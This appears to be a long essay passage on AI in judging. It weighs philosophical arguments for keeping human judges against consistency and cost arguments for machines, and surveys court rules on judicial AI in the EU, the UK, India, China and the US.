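In 2017, Stobbs, Hunter and Bagaric proposed trialling AI alongside judges. Bagaric blames inconsistency on judges' reliance on intuition, saying in Swinburne University of Technology's *Artificial intelligence to enhance Australian judiciary system* (2018) that "different judges have different intuitions". He expects AI to make sentencing quicker and more transparent, and to remove the subconscious bias that he thinks leads to harsher sentences for Indigenous offenders. Hunter warned against rushing to replace judges and wanted extensive pilot programmes first.

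The software would give magistrates and judges historical and predictive data. It might show, for example, that an offence closely resembles five others and prompt them to explain why the proposed sentence is so different. QUT's *Could algorithms help magistrates and judges in making sentencing decisions?* reports that the team was seeking money in 2019 to build a test version for judges in Queensland and Victoria.

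Hunter is cautious about the timing of automated sentencing more than the principle. He sees no reason why decision support should not eventually become automated sentencing, and points out that judges already play no part in the penalties for more than 90% of criminal offences, most of which end with an infringement notice. He considers speed cameras a form of automated sentencing that the public has come to accept. They are a helpful precedent for fines, especially where a driver can still ask a court to review the case, but a much weaker one for prison.

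BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) reports on a pilot in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak, where an AI recommended sentences in real rape and drug possession cases. Judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases. Some gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave harsher ones because they thought the recommendation would not deter people enough. The judges may have improved the results by noticing facts that the program had missed, or they may have made sentencing less consistent by applying their own views about deterrence. The one-third figure does not show whether the judges or the program did better.

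Bagaric and Gabrielle Wolf acknowledge in *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) that the quality of a computer's decisions depends on its data and algorithm. Thomsen thinks past sentences are bad data for a program to learn from, because courts tend to punish too harshly. He would instead have people write the rules by hand, based on a theory of just sentencing. A judge would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances and enter the answer, and prosecutors would still choose the charge, so the inputs would still be somewhat inconsistent.

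Philosophers have several rival theories of just sentencing, and somebody would have to choose among them or combine them. Chiao's *Predicting Proportionality* avoids this by proposing an algorithm that predicts what a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as a proportionate sentence. The algorithm could reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but it would keep any mistake that most judges share, including a large one if Thomsen is right about harshness.

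### Delay and cost

Replacing judges with programs might be justified even if the programs were no better at reaching the right result. Volokh would accept justice of equal quality if it came faster and at much lower cost, because many people cannot afford to go to court. In India, for example, the courts have had more than 50 million cases pending since 2023, and about three quarters of the people in prison are waiting for their trials to end. A man in jail without bail might have to choose between a machine's ruling today and a judge's ruling in three months. If he would probably get bail from either, the machine could be the better choice for him even if it made slightly more mistakes.

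It is less clear how much machines would shorten the queue. Cases also stall because witnesses don't turn up, lawyers ask for adjournments or the police are slow to produce evidence, and a faster judge can do little about these delays. Governments could also appoint more judges, although this costs more. And if going to court became quick and cheap, more people would do it. That would be good for those who now go without a ruling, but the backlog might shrink less than expected. The argument from delay is most convincing for simple cases that a court can decide on paper, because the parties are mainly waiting for someone to read the file.

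### Solove and Matsumi's reply

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines should decide because people do it so badly. They agree that human decisions are often bad, but deny that this makes machines fit substitutes, because machines decide in a fundamentally different way and can be bad at different things.

Solove and Matsumi are right about the logic. The dice experiment is evidence that lawyers are suggestible, but not that a program would sentence well. The more careful advocates of machines don't infer one from the other, though. Volokh asks for a contest, Chiao for a comparison, and Stobbs, Hunter and Bagaric for a trial of the technology. To answer them, Solove and Matsumi need reasons to think that machines would do badly, and they offer several.

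One objection to letting machines decide is that they give too much weight to whatever is easy to count. This is a fair criticism of a points table, but less convincing against a language model that reads the lawyer's whole argument. Such a model might still give parts of the argument the wrong weight.

Another objection is that many legal decisions have no correct answer. An algorithm may predict whether someone will offend again, but the prediction doesn't determine how much that risk should affect the sentence, and courts may give it too much weight simply because they have it. This objection seriously weakens any claim that a program gives more *accurate* sentences. It does less to defend the present system, because people who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree that a roll of the dice should not add three months to a sentence.

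Solove and Matsumi argue that inconsistency can be useful. A biased program applies its bias to everyone, whereas biased judges each hear only some of the cases. Suppose 100 people with foreign accents come before 100 different judges, and ten of the judges add a year to the sentence because of the accent, for a total of ten extra years in prison. A program with the same bias as those ten judges would add 100 years. But a program with the average bias of all 100 judges would add about five weeks to each sentence, or ten years in total. Scale is dangerous when a program is more biased than the average judge, and a court can test for this. Volokh suggests giving the program the same case twice and changing only the defendant's race. Nobody can reliably do that with a judge, who would remember the first case.

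The argument that inconsistent rulings may reflect a society's mixed feelings about an issue is hard to accept for asylum. It would mean that a Colombian in Miami should put up with a 5% chance of asylum because the country is divided. Disagreement between judges does have one clear benefit, though, because a higher court can see two answers to the same legal question and choose between them. If one program decided every case, the second answer might never appear.

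A program that decided every case would also give great power to the people who set its rules. Thomsen worries about penal populism, in which politicians win votes by promising harsher punishment. Judges with some discretion can soften a harsh policy when it produces a cruel result, but a program would apply it to everyone until somebody changed the rules. Thomsen defends automated sentencing in principle, but he concludes that this danger may be reason enough not to try it.

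## The case that judgement must come from a person

A country with restrained politicians could largely ignore Thomsen's worry about penal populism. But several philosophers and lawyers object to machine judges even there, and even if the machine gets every sentence right. They try to explain what people lose when no human being decides their case, which Walsh left vague when he wrote about liberty and humanity.

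Their answers concern a community's blame, moral conversation, equality between judges and defendants, and the respect officials owe citizens. These arguments are separate, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

### Condemnation

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses a community's resentment and disapproval, which is one way a fine differs from a tax. If a serious crime went unpunished, the law would seem to condone it. The length of a sentence also shows the offender and the victim how wrong the act was.

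In 2023 the philosopher Isaac Taylor used this idea to argue for limits on sentencing algorithms. He imagines two judges. Judge Judy weighs each case herself, while Judge Joe always imposes whatever sentence a program recommends. The program is as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence, but Taylor thinks that something is still missing from Joe's courtroom:

1. It is valuable for a sentence to condemn the offender on the community's behalf.
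2. A sentence does this only if somebody who can speak for the community has decided how severe it should be.
3. Joe has not decided how severe any of his sentences should be.
4. So Joe's sentences do not condemn anyone.

Joe can explain why he adopted the program, but it would make little sense to ask him why one burglar got two years and another got three. He is legally free to reject every recommendation, so the argument applies to decision support as well as machine-made decisions. Taylor suspects that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, would make many real judges more like Joe than the rules are meant to allow.

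Taylor's conclusion allows someone other than a judge to make the decision. Officials at a public agency could design a program that gives a sentence twice as long for one crime as for another, and the condemnation would then be theirs. Taylor calls his requirement "meaningful public control". Machine learning makes it hard to meet, since nobody writes the rules that the system uses. It is also hard to meet with a private product such as COMPAS, unless the government specifies closely what the company must build. But if a public agency wrote all the rules by hand, a program could apparently meet the requirement without a judge.

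In a reply to Taylor, Ryberg doubts that the sentencing process needs to condemn anyone, because offenders already learn from the conviction that they did wrong, and from a sentence of two years in prison how wrong it was, however the court arrived at that length. He also imagines a president who apologises to a minority that the state has mistreated and uses an algorithm to calculate the compensation. Ryberg finds it hard to believe that using the algorithm would undermine the apology.

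The analogy is weaker than it looks, because compensation mostly measures what the victims lost, whereas a sentence, on Taylor's view, measures blame. A closer comparison would be a president who let an algorithm choose how strongly to word the apology. We expect presidents who use speechwriters to read the speech and mean it, and Joe does nothing similar.

Ryberg has a stronger argument about the conviction. If a jury's guilty verdict conveys most of the blame, a court could keep its juries and automate its sentences, losing only the finer gradations of blame. Ryberg also points out that Taylor has no evidence that victims benefit from condemnation at sentencing in particular, and that Taylor does not weigh the value of this condemnation against that of more consistent sentences.

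### Moral address

Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* suggests that the essence of sentencing may be an encounter between judge and offender. A sentence carries a moral message to the offender, the victim and society, and a human judge can deliver it "as one moral agent to another". Without that encounter, an offender might accept that the community has condemned the crime but still feel that nobody has spoken to her. The post argues that current AI cannot take part in this exchange because it does not understand morality.

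A Leiden Law Blog post summarising the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* concedes that human judges sentence inconsistently and that some communicate poorly. It adds that a judge's brain is a black box too, because written reasons cover only the influences the judge is aware of. The chapter compares judges and machines by whether they can make a *legitimate* decision, and a machine might fail to do that even with an excellent record.

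An obvious compromise is for a machine to choose the sentence and a judge to deliver it. A burglar would still hear from a person that she had made a family afraid of their own home, that the court had noted her remorse, and that she would serve 14 months. If the judge means every word, it is not clear what the burglar loses when a machine chooses the sentence.

But she might ask why the sentence is 14 months and not ten. A judge who did not choose the number can only repeat the program's reasons or admit to not knowing, and there is little moral conversation when one side cannot defend its position. This is a good reply, although it also counts against mandatory sentences, which judges must impose even when they think them too harsh.

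Lord Sumption considers empathy necessary for judging in general. In a June 2026 *Daily Telegraph* article, reported by Scottish Legal News, he writes that AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people's aspirations and failings. He therefore wants judges to check AI-generated material for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy.

Sumption's argument is partly about results, because a judge who cannot imagine why a frightened witness lied may get the facts wrong. Volokh's contest could test that part, and a program might pass. If Sumption also means that a litigant deserves a judge who actually feels something, a contest could not settle that question.

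### Role reversal

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, judges must be people who could themselves stand trial. Such judges decide cases with the thought "there but for the grace of god" in mind, and a community whose members judge one another in this way is governing itself. A machine cannot take part because it has no liberty to lose. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would therefore keep some judgement human, even if machines became better in every practical respect, until machines could also be defendants.

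Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that changing places is only a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, human judges who could never face trial might grow callous or bend the law in their own favour. A program has no crimes of its own to excuse, so it may not need the possibility of trial to restrain it.

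This works well for callousness and favouritism, but less well for self-rule, because a program cannot provide self-rule just by being impartial. Perhaps voters could govern themselves by choosing the program and living under its rulings, much as they do by electing people to make laws. The dispute then depends on whether self-rule requires citizens to judge each case or only to control the rules for judging.

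Existing courts are also a problem for the argument. The Miami judge who granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants will almost certainly never have to seek asylum in the United States. An adult who sits in a youth court will never be a defendant there. Either these courts lack something essential to judging, or judges don't need to be able to change places with the people they judge. The criminal jury, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, fits the argument much better because jurors come from the same public as defendants.

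Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later linked their argument to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that people find it easier to be merciful when they could be in the other person's position, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. However, Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, points out that legal rules can themselves contain mercy, as when sentencing guidelines count repentance as a ground for leniency. A program could apply such a rule. It could not be merciful in the stricter sense of freely giving up a punishment it had every right to impose, but a prisoner released early under the rule might not care about the difference.

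### The weight of a verdict

In *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026), Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government, argues that jurors should find it hard to reach a verdict. They imagine being in the defendant's position and know that they might be about to hurt an innocent person. A machine can measure how much doubt there is, but jurors also have to work out what kind of doubt they have. Their doubt may mean that they should keep talking, or that the evidence is too weak.

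If this burden is valuable because it makes jurors careful, researchers could look for other ways to improve verdicts. For example, a language model could be set up to report whether a verdict is uncertain because a witness is missing or because two witnesses contradict each other. But Chakravarti also thinks that a jury's decision shows a willingness to answer for a punishment. That willingness would matter even if it never changed a verdict, because a country that could imprison people without anyone being troubled by it might come to do so too easily.

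The history Chakravarti draws on is awkward for this view. The legal scholar James Whitman traces the reasonable doubt rule to medieval Christians who were afraid to judge because they thought judgement belonged to God. He suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort" by spreading the responsibility among twelve people. These rules made the burden lighter, and a machine could be seen as one more way to lighten it, although a juror who shares responsibility with eleven others still has some. The argument is also mainly about verdicts in criminal trials, and defendants who plead guilty never face a jury.

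### Reciprocity between citizens

Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, wants to show that machine judges have a serious weakness even where they should do best. He therefore sets equity and mercy aside and looks only at the rule of law, which he defines narrowly as the requirement that laws be public, clear, stable and possible to obey, and that officials apply them. Consistency is part of this ideal, and human judges are often inconsistent, so machines start with an advantage. He focuses mainly on appeal judges, who apply the law to a given set of facts.

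He argues that the ideal matters because it respects people's rational autonomy, their ability to step back from habits and desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their own judgement. A shopkeeper might read her contract, refuse a late delivery and expect the court to apply the same law if the supplier sues. If the court applied some other rule, her reasoning would have been useless.

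Tasioulas then argues that a judge needs this ability too in order to respect it fully in others. One reason is that a human judge can explain a ruling by giving the legal reasons that led to it, while the reasons a machine gives may not be the ones that produced its ruling. He thinks machines would fall short even if that problem were solved. A human judge commits herself to following the law and to this ruling as the right application of it, so she can answer for it to the person who lost. A machine cannot commit itself to anything, and although its designers can answer for the system in general, none of them decided that the shopkeeper should pay.

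Tasioulas calls the remaining value reciprocity. The shopkeeper used the law to decide what to do, the judge uses the same law to decide the case, and each recognises the other as somebody who can reason about it. They reason together in court, where the shopkeeper argues her case and the judge responds. Tasioulas borrows a comparison from Plato between a doctor who prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient, and one who listens, explains the illness and treats the patient as a partner in the cure. In this comparison, a machine-learning system resembles the hurried doctor even when its decision is correct.

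Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal sympathises with this argument. But in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024), she observes that the public accepts juries even though they give no reasons and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. She suggests that the real problem with machines may be the complete absence of a human and moral framework.

If juries are acceptable, a court can evidently decide some cases without explanations. Jurors also do not have to defend their verdict afterwards, so they are hardly more answerable than a machine. The argument for a human judge then depends mostly on reciprocity. Tasioulas thinks juries extend reciprocity by giving ordinary citizens a part in judging, but Stern thinks juries lack it because they never show that they considered what each side said.

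Tasioulas expects critics to object that he compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges sometimes decide first and find reasons later. He answers that human judges could at least do better, and that this possibility gives people a valuable kind of hope. This hope is little comfort to a litigant whose judge did not listen. Chiao would instead compare machines with what judges usually do.

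The quality of judges also varies between countries. Stern notes that where politics influences the courts, a judge's stated reasons may not be the only reasons for the decision, and machines might have advantages there that they lack elsewhere. But the government could also influence the machine's design, and that might be harder to notice.

Despite his criticisms, Tasioulas does not rule out machine judges. Greater accuracy or speed could outweigh what people lose, and he expects the answer to differ between kinds of case.

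### Whether people would accept a machine's ruling

Tasioulas also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know a human might make more errors. This is close to the test that the protests over A-level grades did not provide. But it is only a remark about people Dhami has met, and she herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something of real value, though they may also be hoping for a judge who makes mistakes in their favour.

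Sumption turns the same preference into a practical argument. According to Scottish Legal News, he expects people to accept adverse decisions less readily if they seem to come from a machine, and he thinks confidence in the courts depends on human judges. This is a serious consideration for any court today, since a ruling settles little unless the losing side accepts it. It is a weaker basis for a permanent rule, because the preference may not last. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time call for AI decisions instead of human ones, and drivers have already got used to speed cameras.

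### Four hard cases

A principle that seems right in a murder trial may be too demanding for a small claims court. The table applies the premises of the four arguments to a judge who signs a machine's draft without weighing the case, a statute that fixes the penalty for an offence, a camera system that issues speeding fines, and a machine that decides whether a customer owes a shop £900.

| What the argument requires | Judge signs a machine's draft sentence | Fixed statutory penalty | Automatic speeding fine | Disputed debt of £900 |
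|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation by somebody who speaks for the community | Not met, unless public officials control the program | Met, because parliament chose the penalty | Met, though there is little blame to express | Does not apply |
| A moral message from one agent to another | Not met if the judge cannot defend the sentence | Partly met, because a judge can still speak to the offender | Not met, but few drivers would mind | Does not apply |
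| A decision by somebody who could change places with the defendant | Not met, because the judge has not really decided | Met for the penalty, because lawmakers must obey the law too | Met for the rules, because the people who make them also drive | Not met |
| Reciprocity between judge and citizen | Not met | A person must decide guilt but need not choose the penalty | Met only if the driver can take the case to a judge | Not met |

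The arguments from condemnation and moral address cover only punishment, so they give no reason to keep human judges for debts, contracts or most other civil disputes. The role-reversal argument could extend to civil cases, since judges can also owe money, but its defenders build it around the criminal jury. Tasioulas's is the only one of the four arguments clearly meant for adjudication in general.

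Even there, the argument for a human judge is stronger in some cases than in others. If the customer says that she returned the goods, she may want a person to consider her argument. If she never answers the claim, no dialogue takes place, so she would lose little if a machine ruled against her, as long as she could reopen the case.

Fixed penalties are a particular problem for Taylor. Ryberg asks whether a judge who imposes a set fine of $100 on a shoplifter has failed to condemn the theft just because she did not choose the amount. Taylor can answer that the lawmakers who set the fine condemned it. That answer is consistent with his view, but it confirms that he is defending public control of punishment more than he is defending judges.

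All four arguments count against a judge who merely signs a machine's draft, even though a human has formally made the decision. Stern cites reports that a Chinese platform called Phoenix already prepares draft judgments for judges to review and sign, and that courts had used it in more than 15,000 cases by April 2025. Whether those judgments came from a person depends on how much thought the judges gave them before signing.

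### Huq's alternative

Some legal systems already protect human decisions. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal effects, although the law does not apply to criminal investigations. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) concludes that nothing justifies such a right in general.

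Huq thinks accuracy does not justify requiring a human judge, because machines often make fewer errors than people at the tasks both can do. He also doubts that people's interest in taking part personally justifies it, since most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer, which the law seems to allow. He finds "dignity" and "autonomy" too vague to settle anything without a fuller theory. One survey found the US Supreme Court using "dignity" in five senses. This criticism has less force against Tasioulas, who says exactly what he means by rational autonomy and why the rule of law serves it.

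Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A risk score is statistically calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people given a 30% risk of rearrest are arrested again. Huq's right also includes due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* explains that this right entitles people to a good instrument, not to a correct decision in their own case. It adds that individual appeals can even increase the number of errors. If mainly wealthy parents appealed against their children's low grades, for example, human reviewers might raise grades that had been right.

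Huq and Tasioulas disagree most clearly on this point. Suppose a court detains 100 people because each has a 30% risk of arrest. About 70 of them would not have been arrested if released, but if the score is well calibrated and meets the other conditions of Huq's right, none of the 70 has a complaint about the machine under that right. Tasioulas would say that each of them still lacks a person who decided the case and can answer for it. Huq could reply that a less accurate judge might detain 80 such people instead, and that the extra ten would probably rather be free than have someone answer for their detention.

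The two agree more about trials and punishment. Huq would not use machines for morally charged judgements, and he thinks many civil and criminal trials are unsuitable because there is too little past data for useful predictions. His proposal is meant for decisions that officials make in large numbers, such as those about welfare, and for the forecasts in bail and sentencing. A machine could therefore estimate an offender's risk, but it should not decide how much blame the offender deserves.

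Forecasts are hard to separate from moral judgements, however. Solove and Matsumi argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. In a bail decision, a well-calibrated instrument can estimate that a man has a 30% risk of arrest, but the threshold for jailing him is a choice of values, so by Huq's own rule a machine should not set it. A parliament could set one threshold for everybody, or a judge could decide in each case how much risk is too much.

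## The case for machines that advise while judges decide

In decision support, a machine estimates the risk and a judge decides how much risk is too much. Official rules in most court systems favour this arrangement, and there are two main reasons for it. Judges see things missing from the machine's data, while machines are more consistent than judges, so the two together might do better than either alone. The arrangement also keeps a named person responsible for each ruling.

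The hope of better results could fade as machines improve. The argument from responsibility does not depend on how good they are.

### How two flawed decisions can make a better one

In the hypothetical court, the right sentence for a burglary is 24 months. Suppose each of the two judges chooses a sentence and then moves halfway towards the one that Program A or Program B proposes.

| Who decides | Sentence in months | Average squared error |
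|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 18 or 30 | 36 |
| Program A alone | 28 | 16 |
| Judges and Program A | 23 or 29 | 13 |
| Program B alone | 32 | 64 |
| Judges and Program B | 25 or 31 | 25 |

Both combinations do better than either the judges or the program alone. Even Program B helps, although alone it does worse than the judges. Moving halfway toward the program's answer halves the scatter between the judges and, because the judges are right on average, also halves the program's excess harshness.

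But if a program's sentences were wrong by less than about three and a half months on average, they would be more accurate than the halfway ones, and the judges would be making the results worse. The court could give the program's figure more weight, but the judge's share of the decision would then shrink as the program improved.

The judges must also choose their own figure before they see the program's. Otherwise the program's figure could influence theirs, as the dice influenced the German lawyers.

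A court must either jail someone or not, so when the judge and the machine disagree, it has to choose between them. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, the judges and the machine were both wrong about 90 people and disagreed about another 170, and the machine was right about 110 of those. Judges who always recognised which side was right would make only 90 mistakes, while judges who tossed a coin over each disagreement would make about 175. To make fewer mistakes than the machine, which made 150, they would have to pick the right side in more than 110 of the 170 disagreements, or nearly two thirds.

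Evidence that a machine's advice helps judges is not enough to show that the two together beat the machine alone. Judges who cut their mistakes from 200 to 160 with the machine's advice would still do worse than the machine if it made fewer than 160 on the same cases.

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, a judge's override is useful when it rests on U, the useful information that only the judge has, and harmful when it rests on ε, such as tiredness or a dislike of the defendant's manner. The mother of the 21-year-old accused of burglary has promised to drive him to court, which is a good reason to depart from the PSA because the PSA leaves it out. A judge who departed from it because of his missed court date would be counting that date twice, since the score already includes it. A hunch based on ε may feel the same to the judge as one based on U.

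How much the judge can add also depends on the machine. A language model given the lawyers' arguments would already have information about the promise, so the judge's advantage would come mainly from the hearing. The argument from better results is therefore more convincing for simple instruments than for the most capable AI.

### A person who answers for the ruling

*The latest judicial guidance on AI* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) quotes Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, stressing judges' "personal responsibility" for everything produced in their name. Because the judge is responsible, someone who loses a case knows whose reasoning to challenge. A judge who expects to answer for mistakes also has a motive to look for them, even though judges generally cannot be sued over their rulings.

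A judge who has weighed a case can defend the ruling. If a court required an official to answer for a machine's ruling, Tasioulas's objection to relying on designers would apply to the official too, because the official would not have decided the case.

However, a rule can make somebody responsible without giving them real control. Suppose a court gives a judge 60 machine drafts a day and eight minutes for each. If she signs one that wrongly evicts a family, she will get the blame, though she had no realistic chance of finding the mistake. Her name on the ruling would mostly protect the court that set the workload and the company that built the machine. Responsibility is a good reason for keeping a judge only if the judge has enough time and information to decide.

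### European law

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right against any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Article 22 allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Sir Geoffrey Vos also makes consent a condition for machine-made decisions. The second exception would let a parliament set up a machine court for small debts, provided the law protected the parties' rights. The article creates a right without giving a moral reason for it.

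Whether Article 22 covers a ruling depends largely on the word "solely". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains that processing is automated when it happens "without human intervention". If "intervention" is read broadly, a judge's signature might be enough to take a ruling outside Article 22.

The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, a decision is solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone would probably not count as involvement. But the text permits most automated decisions, as long as people can find out about them, respond, contest them and obtain human intervention. A minister can make regulations on what counts as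 meaningful involvement, with Parliament's approval.

The EU's AI Act deals with courts more directly. Its list of high-risk systems, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), includes AI that helps courts research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply legal rules to a particular case. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users have extra duties.

*Recital 61* (2024), part of the Act's preamble, accepts that AI can support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not impose a duty by itself. Its reasons for treating judicial AI as high-risk are possible bias, errors and opacity, and the effects on individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial. These are moral reasons, but they mostly concern the quality of the machine, so a fairer, more accurate and more transparent machine would weaken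 them.

The binding duties include human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. A judge who is aware of automation bias can still be influenced by it, and the article does not require anyone to override the output.

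The EU has postponed these duties for judicial AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the bodies that assess systems were not ready (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

In the examples given in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a program that drafts the reasoning or result of a judgment is high-risk, even for small claims. A program that improves the style of a judge's draft judgment is exempt. So is one that compares the draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft has missed, provided the program does not suggest the answers.

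The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, adds that human involvement does not change a system's classification. A court therefore cannot avoid the duties by having a judge sign every draft. The important factor in the examples is whether the judge or the machine works out the answer first.

### Rules that courts have written for themselves

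In October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales issued a position statement that is stricter about what the judge must do. According to Scottish Legal News, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. Judges may use approved tools with web access switched off, but they must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material they use. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) also applies to clerks and judicial assistants, so a judge cannot avoid the rules by delegating to a clerk.

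A steering group under Birss, the lead AI judge, will assess new uses of AI before they go ahead. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that Birss is also the incoming Master of the Rolls.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary requires that AI safeguard judicial independence and maintain public confidence. Both are moral reasons of a kind for leaving decisions to judges, although they concern the courts as an institution more than the defendant. The public could come to trust machines more over time. Independence is a more durable reason, because the government is often a party in court and could influence rulings by choosing the software.

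India has proposed much more detailed rules. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published a draft of *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, with comments open until 15 July. The draft would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". It would forbid courts to reach a ruling by algorithm alone and require judges to independently evaluate any AI output on the merits or the sentence. No authority could relax these bans.

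The draft otherwise encourages courts to use AI. With approval and supervision, they could use it for transcription, translation, legal research and summaries, and anyone who refused to permit a tool would have to give written reasons. The draft also weakens its safeguards by letting officers skip checking the accuracy of AI output if they record their reasons in writing.

The draft would ban AI that predicts how a dispute will end, and it would ban risk scoring in court for any purpose, including bail. Indian judges could not use an instrument like the PSA even as advice, and the ban would apparently also cover the bail system that Srivastava and colleagues built. The ban is hard to justify by results, since forecasting is the part of judging where researchers can best test whether advice helps. It makes more sense as a moral objection to jailing someone because of what similar people have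 done, but the draft presents human primacy as a principle without offering that or any other defence.

China has the firmest rule about future AI. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbid AI to decide in place of a judge, "disregarding technology advancement", so a better machine would not change the rule. Walsh's conclusion is similar but qualified with "perhaps". The court reserves the power to decide, and the responsibility, for judges, without citing empathy or humanity as the reason.

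Within that limit, the Chinese rules allow AI to help review evidence and write legal documents, partly to make rulings more uniform, and to warn when a ruling deviates from the usual standard. In Hainan province, a system that helps to draft judgments has cut the time spent on written judgments by 70%, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025). In Jiangsu, a platform predicts the sentence, compares it with the one the judge gave and warns if the gap is too large.

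A Jiangsu judge may still give an unusual sentence despite the platform's warning. But the Supreme People's Court lets those who supervise judges refer to AI results, and a warning is harder to reject when a superior might see it. The platform could make sentences more consistent while discouraging overrides that would bring in useful information.

In February 2026 the United States Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit commented on AI, without setting a rule, in a footnote to its decision in a Texas election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the footnote. The trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI as an adjunct to his work on an election case, though the appeal judges were not certain it was this one. They quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and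 added that the public must not get the impression that federal judges outsource their judgement.

eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026) points out that the footnote accompanied a complaint about "shoddy hypothetical analysis", so readers could easily take it to suggest that AI was to blame. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) argues in response that the interview shows the judge using AI responsibly.

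The footnote does not prohibit any particular use of AI or define how much help amounts to a substitute. Concern for appearances provides some justification for it, but it may discourage judges from being open about their use of AI. A judge who talks about using AI risks criticism from a higher court, and can avoid that risk by keeping quiet, even about careless use.

### A judge who adopts a machine's draft

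A landlord sues a tenant for six months' rent. The tenant says he agreed to waive the rent if she repaired the roof, but they put nothing in writing. A language model reads the file and the transcript of the hearing, then drafts a judgment in the landlord's favour. According to the draft, the tenant's story is implausible because none of her messages mentions a deal. The judge reads the draft, checks that the cited cases exist, shortens two paragraphs and signs.

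The next table applies each set of rules as if the case had arisen where they apply, and treats India's draft as if it were in force.

| Rules | Does the judge break them? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because a person read the draft and could have changed it |
| The UK's replacement for Article 22 | Probably not. If her involvement was not meaningful, the tenant would be entitled to safeguards, including human intervention |
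| EU AI Act | No. The drafting tool is high-risk, but the duties do not apply yet, and they would mainly concern its design and use |
| Position statement, England and Wales | Yes, if the draft's assessment of the tenant's evidence displaced her own |
| India's draft regulations | Yes, if she did not evaluate the case independently or if nobody had approved this use |
| China's 2022 opinion | Probably not, because it permits AI drafting and she issued the ruling |
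| Fifth Circuit's remark | There is no rule to break, though the appeal judges might well disapprove |

India's draft would also bar courts from using an unexplainable system where it might materially affect someone's rights, which could rule out the tool altogether. The draft defines an explanation as an account of how the system reached its output. The reasons a language model writes might not qualify, since they may not describe how it actually reached its output. On a strict reading, the draft judgment would be unacceptable however carefully the judge reviewed it.

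The English rule and India's requirement of independent evaluation depend on what the judge was thinking. Suppose one judge listened to the tenant, disbelieved her and decided for the landlord before opening the draft. Another had no opinion until he read the draft and found it convincing. If both made the same small edits, their judgments would be identical, and an appeal court could not tell from the text which of them had decided the case. Counting the edits would not help much either, because a good draft needs few changes.

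The difference could matter a lot to the tenant if, say, she mentioned at the hearing that a roofer had heard the landlord agree to the deal, and the draft left this out. A judge who had thought about her evidence might remember the roofer and ask why nobody had called him as a witness. A judge who started from the draft would be more likely to think its argument was complete.

A court could require judges to record a provisional ruling, with their main reason, before they see the machine's. The record would be some evidence of independent thought, and it would keep the two opinions separate, as the sentencing example requires. But judges could write something hasty to satisfy the rule. Following the rule would also take time, and a court that had adopted AI to cut drafting time by 70% might not want to give up much of the time it saved.

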